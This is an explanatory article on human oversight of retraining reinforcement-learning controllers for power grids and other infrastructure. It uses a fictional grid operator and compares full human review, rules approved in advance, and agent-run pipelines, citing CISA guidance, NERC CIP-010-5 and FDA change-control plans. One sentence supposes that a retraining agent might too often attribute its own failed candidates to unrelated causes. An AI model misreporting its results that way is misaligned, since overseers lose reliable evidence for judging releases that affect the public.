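# Human oversight and automated reasoning in retraining reinforcement-learning controllers for critical infrastructure

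## How a controller is retrained, and where decisions are made

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for what follows. Engineers and researchers have applied it to power grids, heating and cooling plants, and water networks. In these settings, training produces a controller, which is software that takes in measurements from the plant and sets, or recommends, what the pumps, generators, switches or valves should do next. Plants change, so a controller that suited its plant at installation may stop suiting it. The operator (the organisation that runs the plant, including its control-room and engineering staff) then has to train a new one. Engineers used to make nearly all the choices involved in retraining, but software can now make many of them, including software built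 on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. People disagree about how many of these choices operators should continue to make themselves.

### Learning to control a plant

*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) sets out the standard description of the problem for power engineers. At each time step the controller receives a state, which is a snapshot of the plant, and returns an action. The plant then moves to a new state, and a single number, the reward, scores the result. Training adjusts the controller to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

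*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines a heating controller for the ETA Research Factory, a real testbed with two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. The state includes storage temperatures, heat demand, which units are running, and energy prices. Every three minutes the controller picks one of three settings for each of the four components, which gives 81 combinations. The reward includes the cost of gas, electricity and maintenance, plus penalties for water below its target temperature and for switching units on too often. Water that is too cool has no market price, so the engineers had to choose the weights, using the plant's existing rule-based controller as their reference.

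Small choices such as the discount factor, γ, matter a good deal. If γ is 0.99 and the controller makes a decision every three minutes, a saving 24 hours away is 480 steps ahead. Its weight is 0.99 to the power 480, or about 0.008, so it counts for less than a hundredth of the same saving now. Lademann and colleagues name the discount factor as one likely reason the controller failed to exploit swings in electricity prices.

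Reinforcement-learning controllers learn by trial and error, and most algorithms require millions of interactions, according to the review *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025). At one decision every three minutes, a million interactions would take 5.7 years, with a partly trained controller running a real plant throughout. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) warns that the hazards can become life-threatening, and the usual remedy is to train the controller in a simulator and then evaluate it in the real world. Simulation can still require a lot of computing. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier grid benchmark whose baseline controllers took roughly 120,000 processor-hours to train and evaluate.

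When no good simulator is available, a controller can be trained on the plant's own logs instead. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Microgrid Voltage Regulation* (2025) reports workable voltage controllers for a small network with solar power, trained only on previously collected data, some of it low-quality. But operators rarely take unusual actions, so the logs contain few examples of what those actions lead to. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023), a study of a drinking-water plant, describes earlier work that avoided training on operator data for this reason.

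A simulator can also mislead. Over 90 simulated days at the research factory, the reinforcement-learning controller supplied energy at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.8 for the rule-based controller. Over three days on the real plant, its energy was more expensive than the rule-based controller's, at 8.6 cents against 8.3, and it fell further short of the target temperature, by 3.5 degrees against 1.1. Three days from different starting conditions is weak evidence for ranking the two controllers, but the simulated advantage did not carry over even though the engineers had calibrated the simulator on plant data to within about 6% for electrical energy and 5% for gas.

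### Drift

Drift is change in the plant, its demand or its sensors that makes earlier training less representative of current conditions. A trained controller is a fixed mathematical function, so the same measurements keep producing the same action (or the same probability of each action) however the equipment has changed.

New solar capacity is one reason a controller may need retraining. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati et al., 2026) describes local grids that engineers designed for one-way power flow but that now carry power in both directions, with flows that vary far more over time. A controller trained before the solar panels were installed has had little training on sunny middays when power flows backwards, so any action it produces then is an extrapolation from other conditions.

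Replacing a pump changes a water network in a similar way. In one of the training environments in *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a controller runs a town's pumps and has to meet demand without overflow. It practises on a model in EPANET, a hydraulic simulator that represents each pump by a curve relating flow to head, the height to which the pump can lift the water. *WaterAdmin* (2026) gives the curves for one benchmark network. The head of an ordinary pump falls from 500 at zero flow to 100 at a flow of 4,000, while a larger pump still manages 138 at a flow of 8,000. If one replaces the other, an hour of pumping moves a different amount of water. A controller that learned on the old curve could then overfill a tank, or leave the town short of water if the new pump is weaker. This is an inference from how such controllers work, not a measured result, but WaterWorld's *Understanding Calibration of Water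 Distribution Models* does list inaccurate pump curves among the many reasons why a model fails to match its network.

Hoppe and colleagues measured something close to the effect of a mismatch between model and plant, using the layout of a real German grid and synthetic operating data. They added random errors, typically around 5%, to the electrical parameters of every line, trained a controller on this distorted grid, and then ran it on the undistorted one. A controller trained on an accurate model removed 98.9% of the total violation of voltage and loading limits. The one trained on the distorted model removed 79.6%, and the number of cases with some violation remaining rose from 60 to 301. A separate classifier, used to detect whether there was any violation, missed 9.2% of violations, up from 0.3%. The errors seem to have made voltages look higher in the model than they were, so the controller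 intervened too little.

Noise in the measurements, by contrast, barely mattered (98.8%). Whether a controller left unchanged gets worse therefore depends largely on what changed around it, and also on its training history. *Battery Energy Storage Sizing in PV Ramp-Rate Smoothing* (2026) moved battery controllers between three solar sites and found that the one trained at the site with the most erratic output did well at the two calmer sites.

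Drift usually comes from several changes rather than one distinct event. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (Coblin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists rainfall, temperature, filter condition and gradual sensor error as causes at a water treatment plant in Alberta. For industrial heating, Lademann and colleagues add wear, new components and new tariffs. After any of these, engineers may have to revise the simulator, retrain the controller and search again for good training settings.

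### An invented grid operator

Estmark is a fictional grid operator, and its numbers are invented, but its tools resemble real ones. It runs a high-voltage transmission grid in a region where new solar farms connect every month, and congestion is a recurring problem. Each line has a thermal limit, and its loading is the flow through it divided by that limit. If the loading stays above 1 for too long, the line disconnects and its power shifts onto neighbouring lines, which may then overload too.

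Estmark's control room can pay generators to change their output, which is expensive. It can also rearrange the network by switching lines in and out or by splitting a substation into two electrical nodes. Switching costs almost nothing, as van der Sar and colleagues explain, but there are many options to choose from. A competition grid with only 36 substations had about 65,000. The low cost and the number of options make a learned controller attractive. Estmark's controller receives the state of the grid every five minutes. When any line passes 95% of its limit, the controller carries out a switching action, which control-room staff can reverse.

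Every Sunday night Estmark retrains this controller in a grid simulator, and the new version takes over on Monday at 06:00. The simulator is the same type as Grid2Op, an open-source package from the French transmission operator RTE that simulates a grid in five-minute steps. *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of standard grid-control tasks built on RTE's simulation framework, has contributors from the real operators RTE, Britain's National Grid ESO and Germany's 50Hertz.

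### One week, four decisions

The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes practical use as a repeating loop of deployment, offline analysis and redeployment. The retraining pipeline is the part of that loop that runs from new data to a new controller in service. At Estmark, the pipeline starts on a schedule. An alarm for falling performance or a work order for a new transformer could start it instead. Once the pipeline is running, a person or an automated system has to make decisions at four control points: training data, simulator configuration, validation thresholds and redeployment.

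The first step is to choose the training data. Estmark has years of recorded demand, weather and outages, and must decide how far back to go and what to discard as faulty. If it uses only the last eight weeks and those weeks were mild, the new controller will have had almost no practice on a cold evening peak. If it leaves in data from a stuck sensor, training will tie the controller's actions to a meaningless reading. In the solar-battery study, the amount of energy storage the controllers needed varied with the site that supplied their training data, especially when they had to run the most erratic site.

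Simulator configuration covers line parameters and limits, installed solar capacity, which outages to simulate and how much noise to add. If Estmark's simulator still uses last spring's solar capacity, the controller trains on an outdated grid. The German experiment suggests how much performance might be lost as a result, but a detail of its method is more worrying than the size of the loss. Hoppe and colleagues made 20 training runs with different settings and kept the best, scoring each run on the same version of the grid it had trained on. Runs trained on the distorted grid were therefore also scored on it, so their scores could not have revealed the loss. The researchers found it because they also had the correct grid and tested on that. Estmark has no correct simulated grid to test on, only the real one, which supplies customers.

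Training follows, usually in several runs with different hyperparameters. These are settings that stay fixed during training, such as the size of the neural network. The best run produces a candidate, a newly trained controller that nobody has yet accepted for service.

A validation threshold is the measured result that the candidate must reach before release. Someone has to pick the measure, the test scenarios and the pass mark. It is good practice to keep the test cases out of training. Hoppe and colleagues trained on 60% of their cases, chose between runs on another 20%, and reported results on the last 20%, so that choosing a lucky run would not inflate the reported results. A pass mark that is too low lets a bad candidate through, but one that is too high leaves the old controller on a plant it no longer fits.

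A wrong choice of measure is harder to notice than a wrong threshold. In the heating simulation, the learned controller beat the old rules on cost, supply, efficiency and emissions, so it would have passed a test with thresholds on those four measures. But its heat and power units ran for an average of 4.4 hours at a time, compared with 15.6 under the old rules, and frequent starts wear the machines out. The controller might have passed a wear test too, because the manufacturer's minimum run time was 3 hours. The benchmark by Pan and colleagues records line overloads and voltage violations separately from the reward, which at least makes such trade-offs visible.

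Redeployment is the decision whether to put the candidate into operation, when, on which part of the grid, and with what fallback. At this stage the pipeline also reaches into operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. Estmark's 06:00 start puts an untried controller in charge just before the morning rise in demand. It might be wiser to start on a quiet afternoon, or to log the candidate's choices for a few days without applying them to the grid. A careless release could also overwrite the old version, leaving nothing to return to. Separate run-time protection may limit the damage. At the research factory, for example, the automation system restores the old rules whenever storage temperature leaves its permitted range.

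A release also affects later weeks. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an accepted version becoming the reference for later comparisons, and warns that unvalidated updates could carry errors into successive cycles. The survey is about training language models, so the parallel with Estmark is only an analogy. If Estmark accepts a poor controller this Sunday and next Sunday's test requires only "no worse than the current one", another poor controller could pass.

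### Scripts, optimisers and retraining agents

Estmark could automate these decisions in quite different ways. A script on a fixed schedule follows an engineer's written instructions without weighing alternatives, using the same eight weeks of data, the same simulator file and the same pass mark every Sunday. If the engineer forgot to include solar growth, the omission recurs every week until a person notices.

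Engineers give an optimiser a range of settings and a way to score them, and it tries combinations and keeps the best. The 20 runs on the German grid are a small example. The search for the treatment plant in Alberta was more elaborate because the plant had no simulator. Coblin and colleagues built a stand-in from its sensor logs, which takes the present readings, finds the most similar moments in the past and draws on what followed them. They made five versions, each missing a different block of the data, and judged every learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the software) by its worst rank among the five.

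The lookup models generally ranked the learning rates correctly. The neural-network models did not, and their simulated readings tended to collapse after 50 to 100 steps in trials meant to last 30,000. The task was to predict sensor readings, not to control the plant, so this is limited evidence, but it does show that an optimiser's choice can be no better than the model that scores it. An optimiser also cannot try settings outside the range that engineers gave it.

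A retraining agent, which is software usually based on a large language model, has no such boundary built in. It takes in logs and results, produces reasoning about them in ordinary language, and then edits files or launches jobs. *LLMZero* (2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, with unrestricted access to its tools and eight sets of written instructions. These cover tasks such as preparing a dataset, writing the reward function, generating the configuration, submitting the training job and diagnosing its progress. Model fees of $635 to $1,146 per task limited the agent to six to nine rounds of training. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), a language model uses summaries of failed attempts to propose the configuration of the next training environment, which is a small-scale version of the simulator decision. Both systems trained language models, and neither involved a plant.

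Some power-grid research gives the language model a narrower job. In *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration* (Tu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), it periodically scores a controller's behaviour during training against operating rules written in plain language. Experts can correct doubtful scores, and the final reward is a weighted sum of the score and the usual physical reward. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) uses a language model every 200 training steps to add to the stock of examples, which increased training time from about 5 hours to 35. The language model has no part in running the grid afterwards in either case. It is a component of a procedure that people set, not a retraining agent, which would itself choose the data, alter the simulator or judge the candidate.

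In computer science, "automated reasoning" can mean formal proof by computer, in which a program derives or checks a proof, for instance that a controller's output can never exceed some limit. From here on, the phrase means software that evaluates evidence about the pipeline and makes choices in it, unless formal proof is mentioned explicitly.

### Three positions

The strictest view is that a qualified person should examine and approve every retrained controller before it enters service. A middle position is that people should approve certain kinds of update in advance. A candidate that meets fixed conditions would then go live without fresh approval, and anything else would wait for a person. The most permissive view is that people should write a retraining specification that sets the objectives, hard limits, permitted changes and conditions for stopping, and that software should make every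 decision within it, including whether to release the controller.

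## The case for human approval of every retrained controller

People who want a person to approve every candidate point first to the harm a bad one can do. Suppose Estmark releases a poor controller that switches out the wrong line and overloads others. Estmark can restore the old software in a few minutes, but that won't repair a damaged transformer or undo a blackout. The households and hospitals that lose power had no say in the release, and they can't move to a different transmission grid. Estmark gains from faster updates while other people carry much of the risk, which is a reason not to leave decisions about acceptable risk to Estmark's own software.

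Someone must also be accountable for each release. Software cannot pay compensation or lose a licence, so the operator is responsible whatever the software decided. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems for a similar reason. An engineer who approves a candidate after studying its test results has made a decision that others can question. If she instead approves a set of rules, and software later releases candidates under them, she is approving controllers that do not exist yet.

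This argument is weaker than it seems, because grids already depend on equipment that acts without an operator's approval at the time. *CIP-010-5*, a standard from NERC, which writes North America's mandatory grid rules, covers schemes that cut off 300 megawatts or more of demand with no operator starting them. Engineers approved those schemes in advance, and few people would say they gave up their responsibility. The best reply is that an engineer can work out what such a scheme will do from its settings, whereas nobody can work out from a retraining specification what next month's controller will do on a windy night with two lines out of service.

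The version number can also be misleading. When a programmer fixes a fault in ordinary software, a reviewer can read the few lines that changed. Retraining can change every weight in the controller (the numbers that training adjusts), and a reviewer can learn almost nothing about how the controller will now behave from a list of those changes. Test results from before retraining are therefore evidence about the old version. Some of that evidence surely carries over, since the new version usually has the same inputs, permitted actions and run-time protection. If training started from the old weights, the two versions may behave almost identically. But someone has to check that they do, and on this view the check has to come before release.

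### The December 2025 guidance

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the nearest thing to official backing for this view. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with seven partners: the US National Security Agency's AI security centre, the FBI, and the national cyber security bodies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

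The agencies ask operators to limit AI's active control of operational technology (OT) without a human in the loop, citing safety and latency (slow response). They are less strict about passive systems, which only make recommendations that staff can put through their existing change procedure. They urge caution with software that acts on the plant directly because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

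CISA and ASD's ACSC come close to describing retraining in one recommendation. Where AI is "actively updating control logic", they advise operators to add points where a person can intervene, using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state. A new controller would ordinarily count as new control logic, so this supports a human decision somewhere in the pipeline, though not clearly for every candidate. Estmark could plausibly claim to have followed the advice if it released routine candidates automatically and called an engineer whenever a result crossed a threshold.

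The agencies also tell operators to set thresholds for going back to a non-AI system, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. The heating plant at the ETA Research Factory had this kind of protection. On the strict view, the fallback matters mainly because reviewers don't have to rush to approve a candidate if the plant can run acceptably without the learned controller.

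The agencies are much firmer about language models, writing that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments. They explain that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information. They use "safety" to mean physical safety, which concerns injury and damage to equipment.

How far that reaches into retraining depends on which choices count as safety decisions. Deciding that a candidate is fit to switch high-voltage lines looks like one, while choosing the size of a neural network probably isn't. Discarding a week of readings as faulty or changing a line limit in the simulator is harder to classify. Holders of the strict view would count these too, because a wrong limit can produce a dangerous controller with excellent test results. The sentence also rests on how reliable language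 models were in late 2025, so better models could weaken it, though they wouldn't affect the argument about responsibility.

The agencies' advice on networks is a further obstacle to unattended updates. They prefer designs that push data out of the OT network to the AI system without giving that system lasting access back in. Estmark can send its logs out this way, but the finished controller has to come back in. The agencies allow new connection paths if the operator approves them and routes them through its existing protected gateways. A person at the gateway would at least know that something new was about to enter the plant.

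CISA and ASD's ACSC give a reason for keeping people involved beyond catching errors. Staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and taking part in decisions helps them keep those skills. An engineer who reviews candidate controllers every week will probably be more useful during a controller failure than one who last looked at the system a year ago.

The guidance still only partly supports the strict view. It is voluntary, it uses the word "limit" rather than the stronger "prohibit", and it does not require a person to approve each retrained model. It also recommends continually updating and refining AI models with new OT data to improve precision and reduce false alarms and missed detections. Because it recommends validation in simulation before deployment, the advice is compatible with approving every version, but it assumes that there will continue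 to be new versions.

### What operators let AI do now

Published descriptions of current practice mostly show AI advising people. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes machine learning in real-time operations as decision support, giving operators insights and recommendations so they can decide faster. CISA and its partners list similar examples for the plant floor, where models spot anomalies, predict when a machine will need maintenance or recommend an action.

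But the same list includes local controllers that run small, previously trained models for tasks such as balancing load or keeping equipment in a safe state. The agencies also expect vendors to sell more devices with AI that can engineer and modify control. One operator's white paper and a list of typical uses cannot show how many operators let AI change OT unaided. They do suggest that a pipeline that retrains and releases a grid controller by itself would go well beyond the uses operators usually describe.

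### Change management on the North American grid

Infrastructure operators already have a procedure for altering important systems, called change management. Traditionally, the operator keeps a baseline, a record of how each system is set up. Anyone who wants to depart from the baseline needs authorisation, engineers test the change, and someone then updates the record. In these terms, the strict view can sound quite modest, because it would only require a new controller to go through the same procedure as any other important change.

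On the North American grid, the relevant rule is CIP-010, one of the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes these standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. In March 2026, FERC's order *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved a new version, CIP-010-5, that moves away from relying on a baseline alone. Operators increasingly use virtual machines, which are software copies of computers and are no longer tied to one server whose configuration someone can record once. The *CMEP September 2026 Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee compliance, puts the mandatory dates for the revised standards in 2028, with early adoption possible.

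Under a baseline rule, whether new weights need authorisation depends a good deal on what the operator wrote down. If Estmark were in North America and its baseline listed the weights file as installed software, Sunday's new file would be a departure from the baseline, and someone would have to authorise it. If the baseline listed only the program that loads the file, the new weights might not need authorisation at all, because that program would not have changed.

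The new version instead requires operators to authorise changes that alter the behaviour of certain cyber security controls, such as network access, protection against malicious code, security logging and authentication. New weights change which lines the controller switches but normally don't affect those controls, so on a plain reading a weights update can fall outside the requirement. NERC lists software updates among the changes that may count, but it leaves each operator to define which changes qualify. Two operators with identical controllers could therefore reasonably disagree about whether new weights need authorisation.

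The testing rule has the same limit. For high-impact systems, the operator must test a covered change before using it in production, either in an environment as close as possible to the real one or in production itself with care to minimise harm. The test is meant to confirm that the security controls still work, so a candidate controller that left every firewall setting intact but overloaded a line each evening could pass.

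CIP-010-5 also allows for automation. NERC accepts records "authorizing systems to automate changes" as evidence of authorisation, and it accepts automatically generated evidence that the security controls still behave properly. A person can therefore authorise the system that makes the changes without authorising each change. This is closer to approval in advance than to the strict view, so supporters of the strict view cannot claim that the grid's own rules already require it.

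They can still borrow its methods. An operator that uses a test environment must record how that environment differs from the real one and how the testers allowed for each difference. If Estmark applied that rule to its simulator, somebody would have to compare the simulated solar capacity with the connected capacity, and would probably find that the simulator still uses last spring's figure.

The revised standards let an operator set aside some requirements when its equipment cannot meet them, and choose an equally effective alternative itself. In the same order, FERC objected that this would remove transparency and meaningful oversight. It ordered NERC to develop clear criteria, compulsory reporting and an annual summary of how operators use the exception. FERC distrusted operators' private judgement, but it settled for rules and reporting instead of the approval of each exception that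 the existing procedure requires.

### Freezing the controller in service

A stricter version of this view also requires the controller's weights to stay fixed while it is in service. Estmark's controller already stays fixed from one Monday to the next. Other controllers adjust their weights during operation as new measurements arrive. If Estmark's did this at every five-minute step, it would go through 2,016 versions in a week, and nobody could approve them one by one.

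Freezing gives the reviewer a fixed file to approve. Estmark can compute a digital fingerprint of the approved file, a short code that will almost certainly change if any part of the file does, and check it daily against the file in use. The new CIP-010 requires operators of high-impact systems to look for certain unauthorised changes at least once every 35 days, but Estmark would have released five controllers in that time, so daily checks would be sensible.

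The most demanding form of the variant would also drop the weekly schedule. Estmark would keep one approved controller until it could show a reason to replace it, and would then repeat every test on the replacement. This would make releases rarer and reviews more thorough, but it would not address drift. The December 2025 guidance does not recommend going this far, and its advice to keep refining models with plant data fits badly with long freezes.

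### What a reviewer would have to examine

Human approval has to cover all four control points, not just the final sign-off. A reviewer who saw only the final scores from Hoppe and colleagues' distorted grid would have had no reason to refuse approval. The hours for Estmark in this example are invented, but they give an idea of the workload.

The reviewer should have three hours to examine the training data, and needs to see which dates the pipeline used, which readings it threw out and why, and which conditions are rare or missing. If the data covers eight mild weeks, the reviewer should ask about cold evenings. If a sensor reports the same value for three days, the reviewer should ask why. Statistical skill helps, but someone also has to know the plant well enough to recognise that a strange reading came from planned maintenance. CISA and its partners similarly say that safety-related edge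 cases are hard to capture and that operators' own expertise is necessary.

A power-systems engineer would have to check the simulator by comparing its line limits, solar capacity and planned outages with Estmark's current records. She could also run the simulator on last week's real demand and switching and compare the simulated flows with the measured ones. A good match wouldn't prove the simulator right about conditions that didn't occur last week, such as losing two lines at once, so she would have to judge those separately. That might take four hours.

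At the validation threshold, a reviewer has to check whether the tests measure the right things, whether the test cases stayed out of training, and whether anyone has moved the pass mark since the last release. The worst results deserve more attention than the average. Reviewers can also run the old and new controllers on the same recorded states and look at where they disagree. Suppose a power line exceeded 95% of its limit in 200 of last week's 2,016 time steps, and the two controllers chose different actions in 60 of those 200. At five minutes a case, someone who understands switching would need five hours to review the disagreements, plus two hours to review the tests.

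Explanations supplied with a candidate controller may not shorten the review much. CISA and ASD's ACSC say it is an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions would be adequate in operational technology (OT). The reviewer can see what the controller does in 60 cases but may never learn why it acts that way.

Checking a redeployment is quicker, taking perhaps two hours, but it needs someone with authority over the control room. That person would confirm that the file is the approved one, that the old version can be restored, that the run-time protection works, and that the staff on shift know what is changing. Anyone proposing to start at 06:00 on a Monday would need to give a better reason than habit.

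The total is 16 hours a week, or about 830 a year, roughly half of one full-time job. Scheduling is harder, because the work is split among several specialists and Estmark retrains on Sunday night for a Monday release. Careful review might delay the new controller's start until Wednesday.

### The cost of waiting

The main objection is that those two days of review can also do harm, because the old controller keeps running a grid that has changed. The German grid study gives a rough sense of how much harm a poor fit might do, though it measured errors in a model rather than the effect of waiting. The objection is strongest after a sudden change, such as the loss of a major line, when the old controller may be badly suited to the grid and a better one is ready.

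Defenders of approval reply that if the old controller is too dangerous to leave running until Wednesday, Estmark should switch it off. The control room can go back to paying generators, which is expensive but familiar. Many important changes also come with notice. Estmark knows when a solar farm will connect, so it can train and review a controller for the larger capacity beforehand. The German study's results with measurement noise suggest that some changes don't need a new controller.

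The reply works less well when the fallback is poor, or when drift is so slow that nobody decides to switch to the fallback. If money were all that mattered, reviewing every candidate would be worthwhile when p × q × L is greater than C, where p is the share of candidates that pass the automated tests but would cause serious harm, q is the chance that a reviewer catches one, L is the loss it would cause, and C is the cost of one review, including the delay. With invented figures of 1 in 100 for p, one half for q and €10,000 for C, the loss has to exceed €2 million. A large blackout could easily cost more than that, while a week of slightly worse congestion probably wouldn't.

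If reviewers catch only 1 harmful candidate in 20, the figure rises to €20 million. The case for approval therefore depends heavily on q, which is a fact about reviewers that assigning responsibility cannot settle. People who hold the strict view may also reject the sum as incomplete, because it adds Estmark's savings to other people's losses as if they belonged to the same person.

Defenders of the strict view have more trouble answering the objection about scale. An operator with 40 controllers like Estmark's, each retrained weekly, would need 640 hours of review a week, which is full-time work for 16 people. Reviewers under that pressure might start approving candidates they had barely read. To be consistent, defenders have to accept retraining less often or running fewer learned controllers, and give up some of the savings that made these controllers attractive.

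## The case for updates approved in advance within fixed limits

In a weekly review, specialists would study much of the same material as the week before. Supporters of approval in advance therefore want people to make the main decision once, when they approve the retraining specification that sets the pipeline's limits. Any candidate that meets the specification's conditions can then go into service as a pre-authorised update, without fresh approval. For this to work, the specification has to fix the data sources and the test procedure as well as the goals.

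### A specification for Estmark

Estmark's engineers would have to settle eight things. All the figures here are invented.

| Item | Estmark's rule |
|---|---|
| Objective | Minimise payments to generators plus penalties for overloads. The pipeline may not change the penalty weights. |
| Hard constraints | The controller may switch only at 24 listed substations, each with 11 approved alternatives to its normal layout. At most 2 substations may be away from normal at once. |
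| Data sources | Estmark's own demand, weather and outage records from the last 24 months, with at least 20% of training days from December to February. The pipeline may discard up to 2% of readings as faulty. |
| Simulator ranges | Solar capacity between 1,900 and 2,300 megawatts, and within 1% of the connection register. The pipeline copies line limits from the asset records and may not alter them. |
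| Validation thresholds | On 400 hidden test days, no more minutes of overload than either the current controller or the first approved one, and costs no more than 1% above either. The pipeline cannot see the test days or edit the pass marks. |
| Release scope | Northern region only, from 14:00 on Monday, after eight hours of logging the candidate's choices without applying them. The old version stays ready to restore. |
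| Expiry | 26 weeks after approval. |
| Stop conditions | Two failed candidates in a row; simulated flows that differ from measured flows by more than 3% on average over a week; a line above its limit for 10 minutes after a switching action; staff reversing more than 5 actions in a week; a new type of equipment in the connection register. |

Suppose a 60-megawatt solar farm connects in March and raises installed capacity from 1,950 to 2,010 megawatts. The pipeline reads the new figure in the register, updates the simulator and trains a candidate. If the candidate passes, it goes into service on Monday afternoon without anyone having to approve it. If solar farms keep connecting at 60 megawatts a month, the permitted range will last just under six months, about as long as the specification itself. Engineers would then have to re-examine the grid before renewing the specification.

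In May a 100-megawatt battery connects. A battery can draw power as well as supply it, and Estmark's simulator has no model of one. The register now contains a new type of equipment, so the pipeline stops and engineers decide what to do. Without that stop condition, the pipeline could have left the battery out of the simulator. Solar capacity would still have matched the register and stayed inside its range, but the simulator would have been wrong whenever the battery charged or discharged. A specification therefore has to list the kinds of change it allows as well as the simulator ranges.

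### What the engineer is approving

An engineer who signs a specification can learn a good deal about what future controllers will be able to do, even though she cannot examine them yet. With at most 2 of 24 substations away from normal, and 11 alternatives at each, the grid has 1 + 24 × 11 + 276 × 121 = 33,661 permitted layouts (276 is the number of pairs of substations). Testing every layout against 200 reference cases of demand, sunshine and outages would take about 6.7 million power-flow calculations, or about 19 hours on one processor at 10 milliseconds each. She can then remove any layout that causes trouble from the permitted list before the first candidate controller exists.

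Tight limits make this kind of advance checking possible. If the limit were 3 substations instead of 2, there would be about 2.7 million layouts, roughly 80 times the work. The guarantee also needs run-time protection that blocks any action not on the list. It covers only the layouts, so a controller could still choose a poor layout from the permitted ones, or do nothing when a line needs relief, and only the tests on each candidate could reveal that.

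Whether the arrangement saves work depends on how often candidates fall outside the limits. Let S be the hours needed to write and approve the specification, n the number of candidates before it expires, a the hours of routine checking per candidate, f the share of candidates that go to a person, and r the hours for a full review. The total is S + n(a + f × r), compared with n × r if people review everything. If r is 16, as in Estmark's full review, and we assume that S is 120, n is 26, a is 2 and f is one in five, the total is about 255 hours, compared with 416. With these values, the saving disappears once f passes roughly 59%.

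If each of 40 controllers needed its own specification, the work would fall from 16 full-time jobs to about 10. If one specification could cover all 40, it would fall to between 5 and 6. Much of the benefit at scale thus depends on the controllers being alike, and operators may be tempted to treat them as more alike than they are.

### The medical-device model

The most developed legal version of this idea comes from medicine. A manufacturer that significantly changes the software in a medical device normally has to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. In December 2022 Congress amended the law on medical devices to provide for predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application, and if FDA authorises it, later changes that follow the plan need no new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change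 Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain when the device uses AI. The current edition of this guidance is from 2025, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises how it applies to each of the main routes to market.

A plan has a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks, including their cumulative effect. In the 2024 edition, FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. The protocol's four components correspond fairly closely to Estmark's control points.

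Data management covers how the manufacturer will collect new data, what it may exclude, and how it will keep the test data away from the software's developers. Most of this falls under Estmark's decision about training data, but keeping the test data secret also matters for the validation thresholds.

Retraining practices cover which parts of the model may change and what should trigger retraining, such as observed drift. Estmark's closest equivalent is simulator configuration, but the match is poor because software that reads X-rays learns from X-rays, whereas Estmark trains and tests its controller in the same simulator. Estmark would therefore have to cover the simulator under data management and performance evaluation as well as retraining practices.

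Performance evaluation corresponds to the validation thresholds. The manufacturer fixes its acceptance criteria in advance and compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. Without the comparison with the original, a series of small losses could go unnoticed, a problem that depends on the statistics of repeated approval. If a version fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it must record the result and leave the change out. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. A retraining agent that investigated its own failures might attribute them to unrelated causes too often, so at Estmark a person should judge the cause.

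Update procedures correspond to redeployment. They cover whether software or people install the change, how users will hear about it, how the manufacturer will monitor the device afterwards, and whether the device can be restored to its previous version.

The FDA's hypothetical examples show how strictly it reads a plan. In one, a manufacturer plans to retrain a patient monitor so that it gives fewer false alarms while its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. The manufacturer can release a version that achieves this under the plan. Another version turns out to predict that a patient will become unstable. That is an improvement, but the plan did not include it or any method for testing it, so the manufacturer has to apply again. In a second example, the plan covers a change to software that recommends ventilator settings, but the manufacturer has to use a different reference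 standard (the agreed measure of the right answer) from the one in its protocol, so this change also needs a new application. By the same reasoning, a candidate at Estmark that scored well on substitute test days would not qualify.

These limits have some legal force. Departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA can seek seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application, so a manufacturer usually cannot widen its limits on its own.

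Estmark differs from a device manufacturer in ways that make this approach harder to copy. FDA, an outside body, reviews a manufacturer's plan before anyone can use it. No grid regulator does this in Estmark's fictional world, and even on the real North American grid, the rules on changes mainly protect cyber security controls. Device makers can also test on data from many hospitals, and FDA recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the training data. Estmark has only one grid. A faulty release could affect every customer on it at once, and the controller's own switching affects the records used to train later versions.

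FDA's examples also differ from high-voltage control in what the software does. In five of the six, the software gives a clinician information, a warning or a recommendation. Only the ultrasound software adjusts equipment by itself, and it adjusts only the settings for taking an image. FDA is willing to consider plans with automatic updates, but describes them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers define clear boundaries for them. FDA's approach therefore gives good support for approving changes in advance, but less for letting software release a new high-voltage controller with nobody watching.

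### European law on planned changes

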